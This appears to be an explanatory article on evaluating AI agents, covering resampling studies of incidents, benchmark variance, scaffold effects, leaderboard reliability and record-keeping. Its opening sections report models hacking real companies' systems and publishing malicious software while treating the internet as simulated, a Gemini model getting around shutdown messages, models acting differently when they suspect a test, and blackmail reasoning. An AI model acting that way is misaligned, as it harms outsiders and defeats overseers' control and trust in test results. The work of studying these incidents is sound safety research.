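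Much of the new evidence came from *resampling*, in which researchers cut a recorded trajectory at a chosen action, edited something the model had seen, and had the model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool responses.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. The table shows how often the model acted against the company's site when resampled.

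| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record of a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made no difference, unsurprisingly, since the model had already recognised that it was. When researchers interrupted the model with questions, 89% of its answers stated that the company was real. 75% stated that the model had permission, which was the false belief that mattered. The percentages in the table fit 48 attempts per row, so the 0% in the last row is probably compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

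Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 outside machines had installed it. Researchers resampled the model from just before it committed to that plan and added signs that the registry was real. The share of attempts in which the model said or at least considered that the registry was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step in about 45% of attempts with or without these signs. It stopped publishing there only when it was told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those attempts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

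The third model, an unreleased research model, had broken into an outside system but stopped after recognising a real company's name. In July, Anthropic noted that this was the newest of the three models and that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Resampling from the moment of recognition undermined that interpretation, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The original outcome may therefore have been lucky. With a made-up company name, the model never backed off. This difference is convincing only with many attempts, since a model that backs off 5.5% of the time would still not do so in any of 50 attempts about 6% of the time.

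Researchers also inserted a sentence at the start of the research model's reasoning. The model backed off in 100% of runs when the sentence said the situation was real, 14% when it was neutral, and none when it said the internet was simulated. The result for the neutral sentence shows that inserting text can't by itself explain the 100%. In another experiment, the instructions let the model quit without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of losing its original target, so the lack of an exit had probably contributed to the attack.

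These results partly support the July diagnosis. Clear information about permission or reality stopped each model's original course of action, so the models' knowledge or assumptions were a cause. But the prompt doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5 continued to treat the internet as simulated. When separate copies of the model saw each tool output on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real for only 1% of its actions. A rerun with an accurate prompt might have produced no break-ins, and the evaluator would then have missed the model's bias toward treating the internet as simulated.

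Another case suggests that the misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. The tests may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the resampling.

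Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and staff. METR wants such investigations for the most serious incidents at all AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

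### Starting from the middle or from the beginning

Resampling from the middle of a trajectory estimates how the agent behaves once it has reached that point. A rerun from the beginning also includes the chance of getting there. If an agent reaches a dangerous decision with probability q and then takes the harmful action with probability r, the probability of harmful action by that route is q × r.

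Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of reaching the decision point (q) and the agent then takes the harmful action 60% of the time (r), so the action occurs in 0.6% of full attempts. Suppose also that a correction halves r. If the evaluator resampled each version 100 times from the decision point, they would expect about 60 harmful actions without the correction and 30 with it, a clear difference. If they started from the beginning, the rates would be 0.6% and 0.3%, and they would need about 7,800 attempts at each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's incident runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so running that many attempts would have been impractical.

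However, resampling from the decision point can't measure a change in q. If the original prompt had listed the permitted systems, the agent might never have looked beyond them. Adding that list halfway through doesn't test this, because the agent has already looked beyond them by then. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time. With three of its own turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, and warns that harmful behaviour in resamples may partly continue what is already in the transcript.

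A short continuation may also be a poor guide to later behaviour. If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might almost never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Results also depend heavily on where in the transcript the replay starts. When Anthropic replayed the transcripts with Claude Opus 5, a newer model, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every attempt from the Mythos 5 decision point, but in almost none from the point where the research model first approached its neighbours on the network. Opus 5 was also continuing another model's actions, which it might never have taken itself.

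Edits to a model's own reasoning need particular care. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which models consider blackmail or whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage the action had little effect on average, and the models often ignored or overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced from the same context had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. If an edit changes nothing, the model may therefore have disregarded the inserted text, and the idea may still be relevant. Mythos 5 clearly registered the signs of reality, since they changed what it said about its surroundings.

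Macar and colleagues found that after a sentence is removed from a model's written reasoning, the model can produce the same idea again later. They therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared, and then measured the effect on the outcome. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that set out the plan had a larger effect. The reason a model writes down may therefore not be what drives its action.

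To estimate how often the behaviour arises from scratch, Anthropic built simulated versions of the hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures include the whole path to the action, but they don't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use, because another model controlled the simulation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks create similar conditions.

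### When the agent suspects a test

A correction may also change how much the situation looks like a test. DeepMind found that Gemini often treated the shutdown message as a puzzle to get around. Among attempts in which Gemini didn't comply immediately, it treated the message as possibly part of the challenge in 33% of cases with the original instructions and 89% after the advance warning. This rise doesn't show that the warning made Gemini more likely to treat the message this way, because non-compliance also fell from 93% to 16% of attempts. The warning reduced non-compliance most where Gemini hadn't treated the message as a possible puzzle, from about 62% to 2% of all attempts, compared with a fall from about 31% to 14% where it had.

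Suspicion that a situation is fake can make a model behave better or worse. An earlier Anthropic study, which Schlatter and colleagues cite, found more self-preservation when models said they believed the situation was real. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, by contrast, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake in every run with severe harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also cites work on Gemini models that recognised which bad action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it.

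Suppose an agent misbehaves in 40% of attempts when it thinks it is being tested and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 70% of attempts at the faulty version, the overall rate is 29.5%. If the corrected version looks more natural and the agent suspects a test in only 20% of attempts, the rate falls to 12%. The evaluator might credit the clearer instructions with the whole drop, even though their only effect was to make the test less obvious.

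Comparing only attempts with the same stated belief would expose the problem in this example, but it relies on the agent's account of its beliefs, which may be a result of the behaviour. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 at different points in its transcript, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers shortly after committing to its plan, but in about 15% some 180 actions later, although it was still on the real internet. Asking it privately raised the rate from 13% to 27%. A safer design varies the instructions and the signs of a test independently.

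In Anthropic's simulated reruns, a model that calls the environment fake is right. It may have soundly inferred this from clumsy details, such as messages from supposed humans that read as though a language model wrote them. In the original incidents, the same conclusion was wrong. Recreating that condition exactly would mean putting the agent back on the real internet, where it could harm outsiders again.

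## What single runs can say about which model is better

A clean rerun compares an agent with itself, so anything the old and new tests share cancels out. A ranking compares different agents, so it also requires the same test under the same stated conditions for every model, enough runs to distinguish models with similar scores, and tasks that represent the ability the ranking is meant to measure.

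An evaluator who corrects one score and puts it back into an old table can fail on all three counts. In the earlier example, model A fell from 62% to 54% after a repair, while model B took only the faulty test and scored 55%. Suppose the fault was a leaked set of answers. A table with A's new score and B's old one then has these problems:

- The conditions differ. If the leak added 3 points to B's score, B would get about 52% on the corrected test and fall behind A. There is no standard amount to subtract, since the corrections that Chen and Liu made on τ-bench differed widely between agents.
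- The gap is too small for single runs. Even if B really were 1 point better, A would come out ahead about a third of the time with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.
- The scores measure different abilities. A's score shows how often it can solve the tasks, and B's shows how often it can solve them or find the answers.

Rerunning every model on the corrected test would fix the first and last problems. If that costs too much, the evaluator can publish A's new score separately, as evidence about the leak. The evaluator can also remove every affected result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) dropped a scaffold supplied with τ-bench from their analysis after discovering that the examples it showed the model included real benchmark tasks.

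### Scaffolds and providers

Even when the test has no faults, two rows of a table can differ in scaffold as well as model. According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both are much larger than the 2 to 6 points that separated the best and worst of ten identical runs on the same benchmark.

A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it, especially for open-weight models, which many companies offer. Epoch AI ran several of these models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied by provider. Some providers refused requests, cut answers short or had a lower token limit than they advertised. One provider never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model did equally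 well at all three levels. Epoch AI counted persistent errors as wrong answers in this test, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so the differences between providers should be smaller in a careful evaluation.

Even the programming interface can change a model's score. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Changing the prompt and temperature on GPQA-Diamond had less effect. One model's averages ranged from 74% to 80%, too small a difference to be significant on so few questions.

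Running every model in the same scaffold gives them all the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a shared scaffold (called a harness in the paper) for seven benchmarks. On τ-bench's shop tasks, the published scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the shared scaffold, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. After reading trajectories, the researchers suggest that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its tool calls or didn't fit the required format. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o stayed ahead in the same scaffold, by 44% to 38%. The reversal on the shop tasks is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo is the better model for customer service.

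Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so the choice of scaffold can affect which model scores higher on that test.

How far a leaderboard can be trusted therefore depends on whether it ranks models or agents. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated both for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Their measure is:

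reliability = variance of real differences / (variance of real differences + variance of errors that can change the order)

A reliability near 1 means that a new set of similar tasks would give nearly the same order. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold. It was between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves, because an advantage that a model has in only one scaffold counts as error in that comparison. A results table can therefore be good evidence that one combination beats another but poor evidence about which model is better.

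A table can also have high overall reliability without reliably ordering agents that rank next to each other, because that reliability can come mostly from the large gaps between strong and weak agents. When Hardy and colleagues combined the benchmarks to rank models, many neighbouring pairs were almost as likely to be in one order as the other.

### What HAL could afford

HAL is an attempt to test many models under comparable conditions. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier results covered four or more of HAL's models in the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks. They ran nine models on the nine benchmarks, some in more than one scaffold, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000.

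That budget didn't cover even one run of everything. The team never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated the run would cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at about $800, but a single run of a leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost as much as $2,829.

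Little money was left for repeats, and Hardy and colleagues found few cases in HAL's data where the same model and scaffold had tried a task twice. HAL also saves money by using small versions of some benchmarks, such as 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If an agent's average attempt variance, E[p_i(1 − p_i)], is 0.10, its score from one run on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The difference between two such agents' scores has a margin of error of about 12 points, even if the claim covers only those 50 tasks. Running everything ten times would have reduced the margin to about 4 points and cost about $400,000.

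### Two models that swapped places

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, gave agents 106 long tasks in business software, such as accounting and personnel systems. An agent earns part of the score for each checkpoint it passes. In one task, it has to approve an expense claim, record and pay the bill in a second program, and log the work in a third. Two of the models tried this task three times:

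| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Run 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Run 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Run 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Qwen looks far better at the task in run 0, and Gemini looks far better in run 2. If an evaluator picked one run of each model at random, Qwen would win five times out of nine, Gemini once, and they would tie three times. The researchers restored the software to the same state before every run, so the starting conditions don't explain the differences. They suggest that small early choices sent the agents down different paths.

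They chose this task to illustrate the point, and much of this variation averages out over 106 tasks. But the top three overall scores are close. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%, GPT-5.5 43.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 43.2%, while GPT-5.4 came fourth at 37.0%. The order also depends on the measure. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each completed four tasks in full (3.8%), while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 each completed two. A difference of two tasks is far too small to rank the models.

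### Three leaders within about a point

More attempts do not always show which model is better. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting emails and saved web pages. Each model tried each task three times with every combination of five scaffolds and three levels of reasoning effort, except that one model could not run in one scaffold. This left 53,100 attempts in total.

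The three leading models each made 4,500 attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of them, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%.

We can estimate the margin on these gaps from the published figures. Astra passed at least one of three attempts 75.1% of the time and all three 48.8% of the time, so its results were mixed 26.3% of the time. If p is the chance of passing a given task on one attempt, the chance of a mixed result in three attempts is 3p(1 − p), so Astra's p(1 − p) averages about 0.088. If the other leaders are similar, the difference between two of them has a margin of about 1.2 points for these 100 tasks. Even the 1.1-point gap between first and third is within that margin.

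The margin is wider for a conclusion about everyday tasks in general, since there are only 100 tasks. In the earlier example of two agents on 500 tasks, the choice of tasks alone left a margin of 2.0 points. With the same variance between tasks, 100 tasks would leave a margin of 4.4 points, however many attempts the models made.

The gap between models also varies widely by scaffold, which the averages don't show. Astra led Fable by 4.3 points in a scaffold called Pi and trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, since each score is an average of three attempts and the standard deviation between attempts with the same model and scaffold was typically about 2 points. With each model in its best scaffold, Astra and Fable tie at 65.3% and Sol scores 64.7%.

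For somebody who needs the right result every time, Astra's 48.8% success rate on all three of three attempts is more useful than its 62.5% on a single attempt. The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. Meta's Muse Wonder Full is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on single attempts (47.4% to 47.0%) but behind it on succeeding in all three (26.0% to 29.4%).

### What the tasks and graders reward

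A precise score can rank models on the wrong ability. In ShellBench's restaurant task, the agent has to choose a restaurant and name the files behind its decision, and it fails if it misses any requirement. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. In 331 attempts, they failed only because they didn't name the right sources. Whether those 331 should count as failures depends on what the user wanted. When Koc and colleagues rescored the saved work without the requirements about sources and outdated information, Sol overtook Fable, and OpenAI's Codex moved from fourth to first of the five scaffolds.

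The grader also matters when scores are this close. GPT-6.1 Sol graded every model's work on 90 of the tasks, including its own. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of the individual requirements they checked. In a separate test, 6 of 40 unchanged pieces of work received both a pass and a fail when the researchers repeated the grading.

Faulty tasks can also affect how models rank. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model read each task's instructions, environment and grader, and flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. On some benchmarks it also read recorded trajectories, which usually revealed more faults. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the models'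 leaderboard order.

Most of the auditor's flags are right. Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of major faults it had flagged in 12 leading benchmarks, and at least partly confirmed 91%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could read trajectories, they fully confirmed 92% of a sample of 25.

Removing the same tasks for every model is fairer than correcting one model's score, and it requires no new attempts. But the new ranking may still be wrong. If two models are less than a point apart, removing a random quarter of the tasks could also swap them. The remaining tasks may be less representative, since tasks with complicated environments tend to have more faults. Faulty tasks can also distort scores a great deal without changing the ranking much, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed, so evaluators have to check their effect on each benchmark separately.

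### When one run each is enough

Single runs are cheap, and they are often a sensible way to spend a limited budget. Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 attempts for each of two agents that both score about 50%, with the same variances as in the earlier example. For a claim about tasks in general, the margin on the difference depends on how the evaluator divides the attempts:

| Tasks | Attempts at each task | Margin |
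|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | ±6.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±5.2 |
| 500 | 2 | ±3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3.1 |

An evaluator who has 1,000 suitable tasks should therefore run each one once. This assumes that new tasks cost no more than new attempts and are as good as the old ones. Writing and checking tasks is expensive, so many evaluators have to work with existing tasks.

The extra tasks should also be varied if the ranking is meant to measure agents' general ability. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks to one of HAL's benchmarks would raise reliability by at most 0.10, because the number of scaffolds would still be small.

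Single runs can show which model is better if the gap is large and there are enough tasks. When each model runs once on each of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the gap is about 4.4 points for tasks in general, so a 10-point gap is clear. On 50 tasks, the margin is about 14 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap with single runs needs about 200 tasks.

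These margins account only for chance, and a 10-point gap can also come from a difference in conditions. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds can change a score by that much. A leak that only one model uses can too. In Anthropic's experiment, changing the memory limits moved a score by 6 points. A large gap from single runs is good evidence that one model is better only if both models had the same version of the test, the same resources, and scaffolds and providers that worked properly.

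In ShellBench, the gap between two models depended on the scaffold. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Muse Wonder Full by 11.3 points on average, and by at least 11 points in four of the five scaffolds, but lost by 1.4 points in the fifth, Pi. Anyone who tested both models only in Pi would have concluded that they were about equal. Gemini left no files in 13.7% of its attempts in Pi, so the problem may lie in how Gemini and Pi work together.

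Broader groupings were more stable. Each of the top four models beat each of the bottom six by more than 9 points, even when the stronger model used its worst scaffold and the weaker model used its best. A single run is often enough to place a model in a group like these, but rarely enough to rank it within that group.

### Reporting uncertain ranks

A table that numbers its rows from 1 to 12 implies an exact order. An evaluator can give each agent a range of ranks instead. The best possible rank is one more than the number of agents that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of agents minus those that are significantly worse. Suppose four agents took a 500-task test once each, with a margin of 4.4 points on every difference:

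| Agent | Score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1–2 |
| B | 57% | 1–3 |
| C | 54% | 2–3 |
| D | 48% | 4 |

Grouping statistically tied agents works well when a clear gap separates the groups, as it does above D. It works poorly for A, B and C, because A ties with B and B ties with C, but A is significantly better than C. Putting all three in one group would hide A's lead over C, and drawing a line below A or B would separate two tied agents. Ranges avoid both problems.

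Making more comparisons also produces more false differences. Sixteen equally good agents form 120 pairs, and testing each pair at a 5% threshold would produce about six false differences. The evaluator should use a stricter threshold for a whole table than for one planned comparison.

Resampling is another way to get the ranges. A program draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original, and then ranks the agents on that sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of an agent's ranks gives its range. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) resampled a leaderboard of code-writing models, with 495 attempts per model. Of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models, 12 were too close to rank, including both pairs in the top three. Every model but one had a range of two to four places.

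### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the top score from a table inflates it, just as picking the best of several harness fixes does. The size of the effect depends on how many candidates there were. If N equally good agents get one run each, with a standard deviation of σ between runs, then:

expected top score = true score + c_N × σ

Here c_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for 3 agents, 1.54 for 10 and 2.25 for 50. With σ at 1.5 points, the winner's score would be about 1.3, 2.3 and 3.4 points too high, respectively. The overestimate is smaller when one agent is far better than the rest, because it would win without luck.

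The same formula applies when a developer runs one agent N times and publishes the best run. In the ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best score for Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym was 2.5 points above its average.

Choosing the best attempt separately for each task inflates the score much more. On SaaS-Bench, counting the best of three attempts at each task raised scores by about 8 points. That would move GPT-5.4 from fourth place to first if the three models above it reported ordinary scores. A best-of-three score is a legitimate measure of what an agent can do when it has three tries and a reliable way to pick the best one, but only if every agent in the table is scored the same way.

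Researchers sometimes want the best run. *Automating ML for Science* reports it because one good idea is enough to advance a scientific problem. On one of its problems, the agent found the crucial idea in only two of four runs. The paper therefore doesn't present its benchmark as a leaderboard.

To get a fair score for the winner, an evaluator can rerun the top few agents from the first runs and report only the new results. The lead often shrinks. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, partly because it led by 0.300 on one task. With repeated runs, the difference was 0.0035, and its 95% interval included zero. But new runs on the same tasks remove only the luck in the attempts. If the winner happened to suit those tasks, its score will stay too high until the evaluator tests it on new ones.

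## What must be recorded so that others can rerun a test

To check another team's score by rerunning the test, an evaluator needs to know exactly what that team ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon on two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the maintainers of the official scaffold had since relabelled its versions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

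### What an outsider needs

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, settings and run date | The provider may have put a different model behind the same name |
| Scaffold and harness code, including prompts and retry rules | Changing the scaffold alone can move a score by more than 10 points |
| Environment image and its digest | A package that has changed since can make a task easier, harder or impossible |
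| Limits on memory, time, tokens and attempts | An agent that reaches a limit fails tasks it could otherwise solve |
| List of tasks, with task and grader versions | Two versions of a grader can give different verdicts on the same work |
| Every attempt, including errors, exclusions and reruns | Leaving out failed attempts raises the score |
| Full trajectories and final states | Nobody can regrade, replay or look for leaked answers without them |

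An environment image is a saved copy of the files and software the agent works with. Evaluators often identify it by a tag, such as "latest", but the maintainers can later move the tag to a different image. Evaluators therefore need to record the image's *digest*, a code computed from its contents that changes whenever they do. They also have to keep the image itself, because a digest can't recreate it. Build instructions are a poor substitute, since a new build may download newer packages.

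A token limit can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so even that score was not the best the model could do.

Records should describe the agent's actual conditions, which may differ from the intended ones. In Anthropic's cyber tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, the prompts were wrong about internet access, so a copy of them would only have repeated the error. The evaluator should test the connection from inside the environment and save the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also recommends recording which credentials the agent had and whether it affected other people or live systems.

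Missing records can make a failure impossible to interpret. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), two agent systems both failed on 28 prompts. The records didn't show whether those tasks were too hard or the systems lacked something they needed, such as a file or a tool.

### How far practice falls short

Li and Storhaug (2026), in *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, report that papers often leave out so much about their evaluations that nobody can reproduce the results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to measure how much is missing by examining the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older non-agent tests, along with the public code for each. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas. The table shows the average scores.

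| Area | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the benchmark and grader, and tasks used | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model and settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave an image digest or the cost of running the models. Cost figures help outsiders decide whether they can afford a rerun, and can also show that a high score took hundreds of tries at each task.

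The agent papers score lower than the older tests mainly because of the cost, versions and failures categories. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold and environment category, which doesn't apply to the older tests, is partly responsible, but that category raises the agent papers' overall score. The papers average 0.44 in it, and without it their overall score would fall to about 0.36.

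The individual scores depend heavily on the auditor's judgement. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state that the models used greedy decoding and had one attempt per task, and neither names the software that ran the open-weight models, but SWE-bench got 0.5 for model settings and AgentBench got 1. Twelve papers are also a small sample, and later papers that report scores on these benchmarks may disclose more. The absence of digests is a firmer finding, because checking whether a paper gives one takes little judgement.

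The auditor found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore expect software that records these details automatically to help more than stricter peer review. They supply patches of about 30 lines that make two agent programs save a summary file at the end of every run.

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for testing or training agents to see how they handle crashed attempts, broken graders and unreadable answers. None reports the number of failed, errored or skipped attempts beside the headline score. One repository handles failures in two ways, so there are 51 cases. In 31 of them the software drops failures without a visible count, in 11 it silently includes them in the score, and in 9 it logs them somewhere else. The researchers picked repositories to cover different kinds of software, so these proportions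 may not hold more widely.

A report should state how many tasks ended without a patch, so that readers can convert between scores that count those tasks as failures and scores that leave them out. Two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified used the same version of GPT-4o, one in a scaffold called SWE-agent and the other in one called Agentless. SWE-agent produced no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless produced none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 if each scaffold is scored only on the tasks for which it produced a patch.

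Masters and colleagues also regraded saved work from several benchmarks under different published rules. Scores on two simpler tests changed by at most 1 point. On τ-bench, checking the agent's tool calls instead of the final database changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest change was 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, where agents enter past machine-learning competitions. There, 34.2% of the entries were above the median, but only 13.3% would have won a gold medal. Both figures are correct but describe different achievements, so a report has to state which rule it used.

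### What a rollout card contains

A *rollout* is another word for an attempt and its record. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a *rollout card* with each score, consisting of:

- The record of every attempt, including the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the replies, the files it produced, the timing and any crashes.
- A list of the rules that turned those records into scores, with the version of each grader.
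- A *drops manifest* for each score, which lists the information the calculation used and the attempts or details it left out.
- A statement of how much of the record is public, and why the rest is not.

Saved records also let researchers answer questions that the original team didn't ask. The GAP benchmark tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Masters and colleagues took 4,855 responses whose text GAP had labelled safe and checked what the agents had done. In 1,002 (21%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, and in nearly all of those it had also written a refusal. The check needed no new runs because the published file included the tool calls.

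A rollout card can't prevent selective reporting, as its designers acknowledge. A developer could still publish a complete card for the best of five runs and leave out the other four.

### What the τ-bench airline logs revealed

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read the logs of 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and concluded that 25 were flawed. In nine, the expected solution broke the airline's written policy, for example by cancelling a booking that customers weren't allowed to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. Excluding these tasks raised the agents' average pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

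These averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so the flaws hid nearly all the success the agents might have had on half of the benchmark. The agents scored 40.0% on the other 25 tasks, but they might score higher or lower on repaired versions of the flawed ones. Nobody has repaired those tasks and run the agents on them.

The method was also bound to raise the score. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed and asked their model judges only whether failed attempts should have passed. This search would have missed tasks that agents can pass without doing the work, a problem Liu found on the same benchmark.

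The flaws are well supported. People checked every task by hand, and a team at Amazon had independently reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50. The model judges were less reliable. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, about a third of which human reviewers considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, about a quarter of which they considered sound.

The logs also showed differences that did not appear in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

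Besides the conversation, the log has to include the instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, because a reader who hasn't seen them can't tell whether a shortcut broke the rules. Kirgis and colleagues also ask for the grader's input, criteria and decision. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends logs detailed enough to replay an attempt and find out why it failed.

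### When the model is no longer available

Even with perfect records, an outsider can't repeat a run if the company has withdrawn the model. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's version name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were the two judges in the τ-bench log study. Other researchers can still read the logs and check the verdicts, but they soon won't be able to run either judge through the companies' ordinary services.

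The same problem affects the dispute over shutdown tests. Of the three OpenAI models in that dispute, only o3 is still available. OpenAI removed codex-mini from its service in February 2026 and o4-mini in October. Once o3 is gone, a critic with a new explanation for the models' behaviour can test that explanation only against the old transcripts. In October OpenAI also shut down the GPT-4o version used for the two SWE-bench submissions, so others can still regrade those patches but cannot repeat the attempts.

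Anthropic's API returns an error when someone requests a retired model. Google sometimes sends the request to a newer model instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was automatically routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rerun under the old name would finish normally and produce a score for a different model. Google announces these changes, so an evaluator who recorded the date of each run can check for them.

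Providers also remove settings and hosted scaffolds. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected any request that sets a temperature. In September, Google released a new version of its hosted Antigravity agent that edits chosen lines of a file. The old version, which rewrote the whole file, was due to shut down less than three weeks later.

Retiring a model is particularly damaging to clean reruns because they need the same model for both versions of the test. When METR moved its tests to new software, it could re-evaluate models under the new setup only because they were still available. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises six months for most models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. An evaluator who suspects a fault in an old test should run both versions before the model's retirement date.

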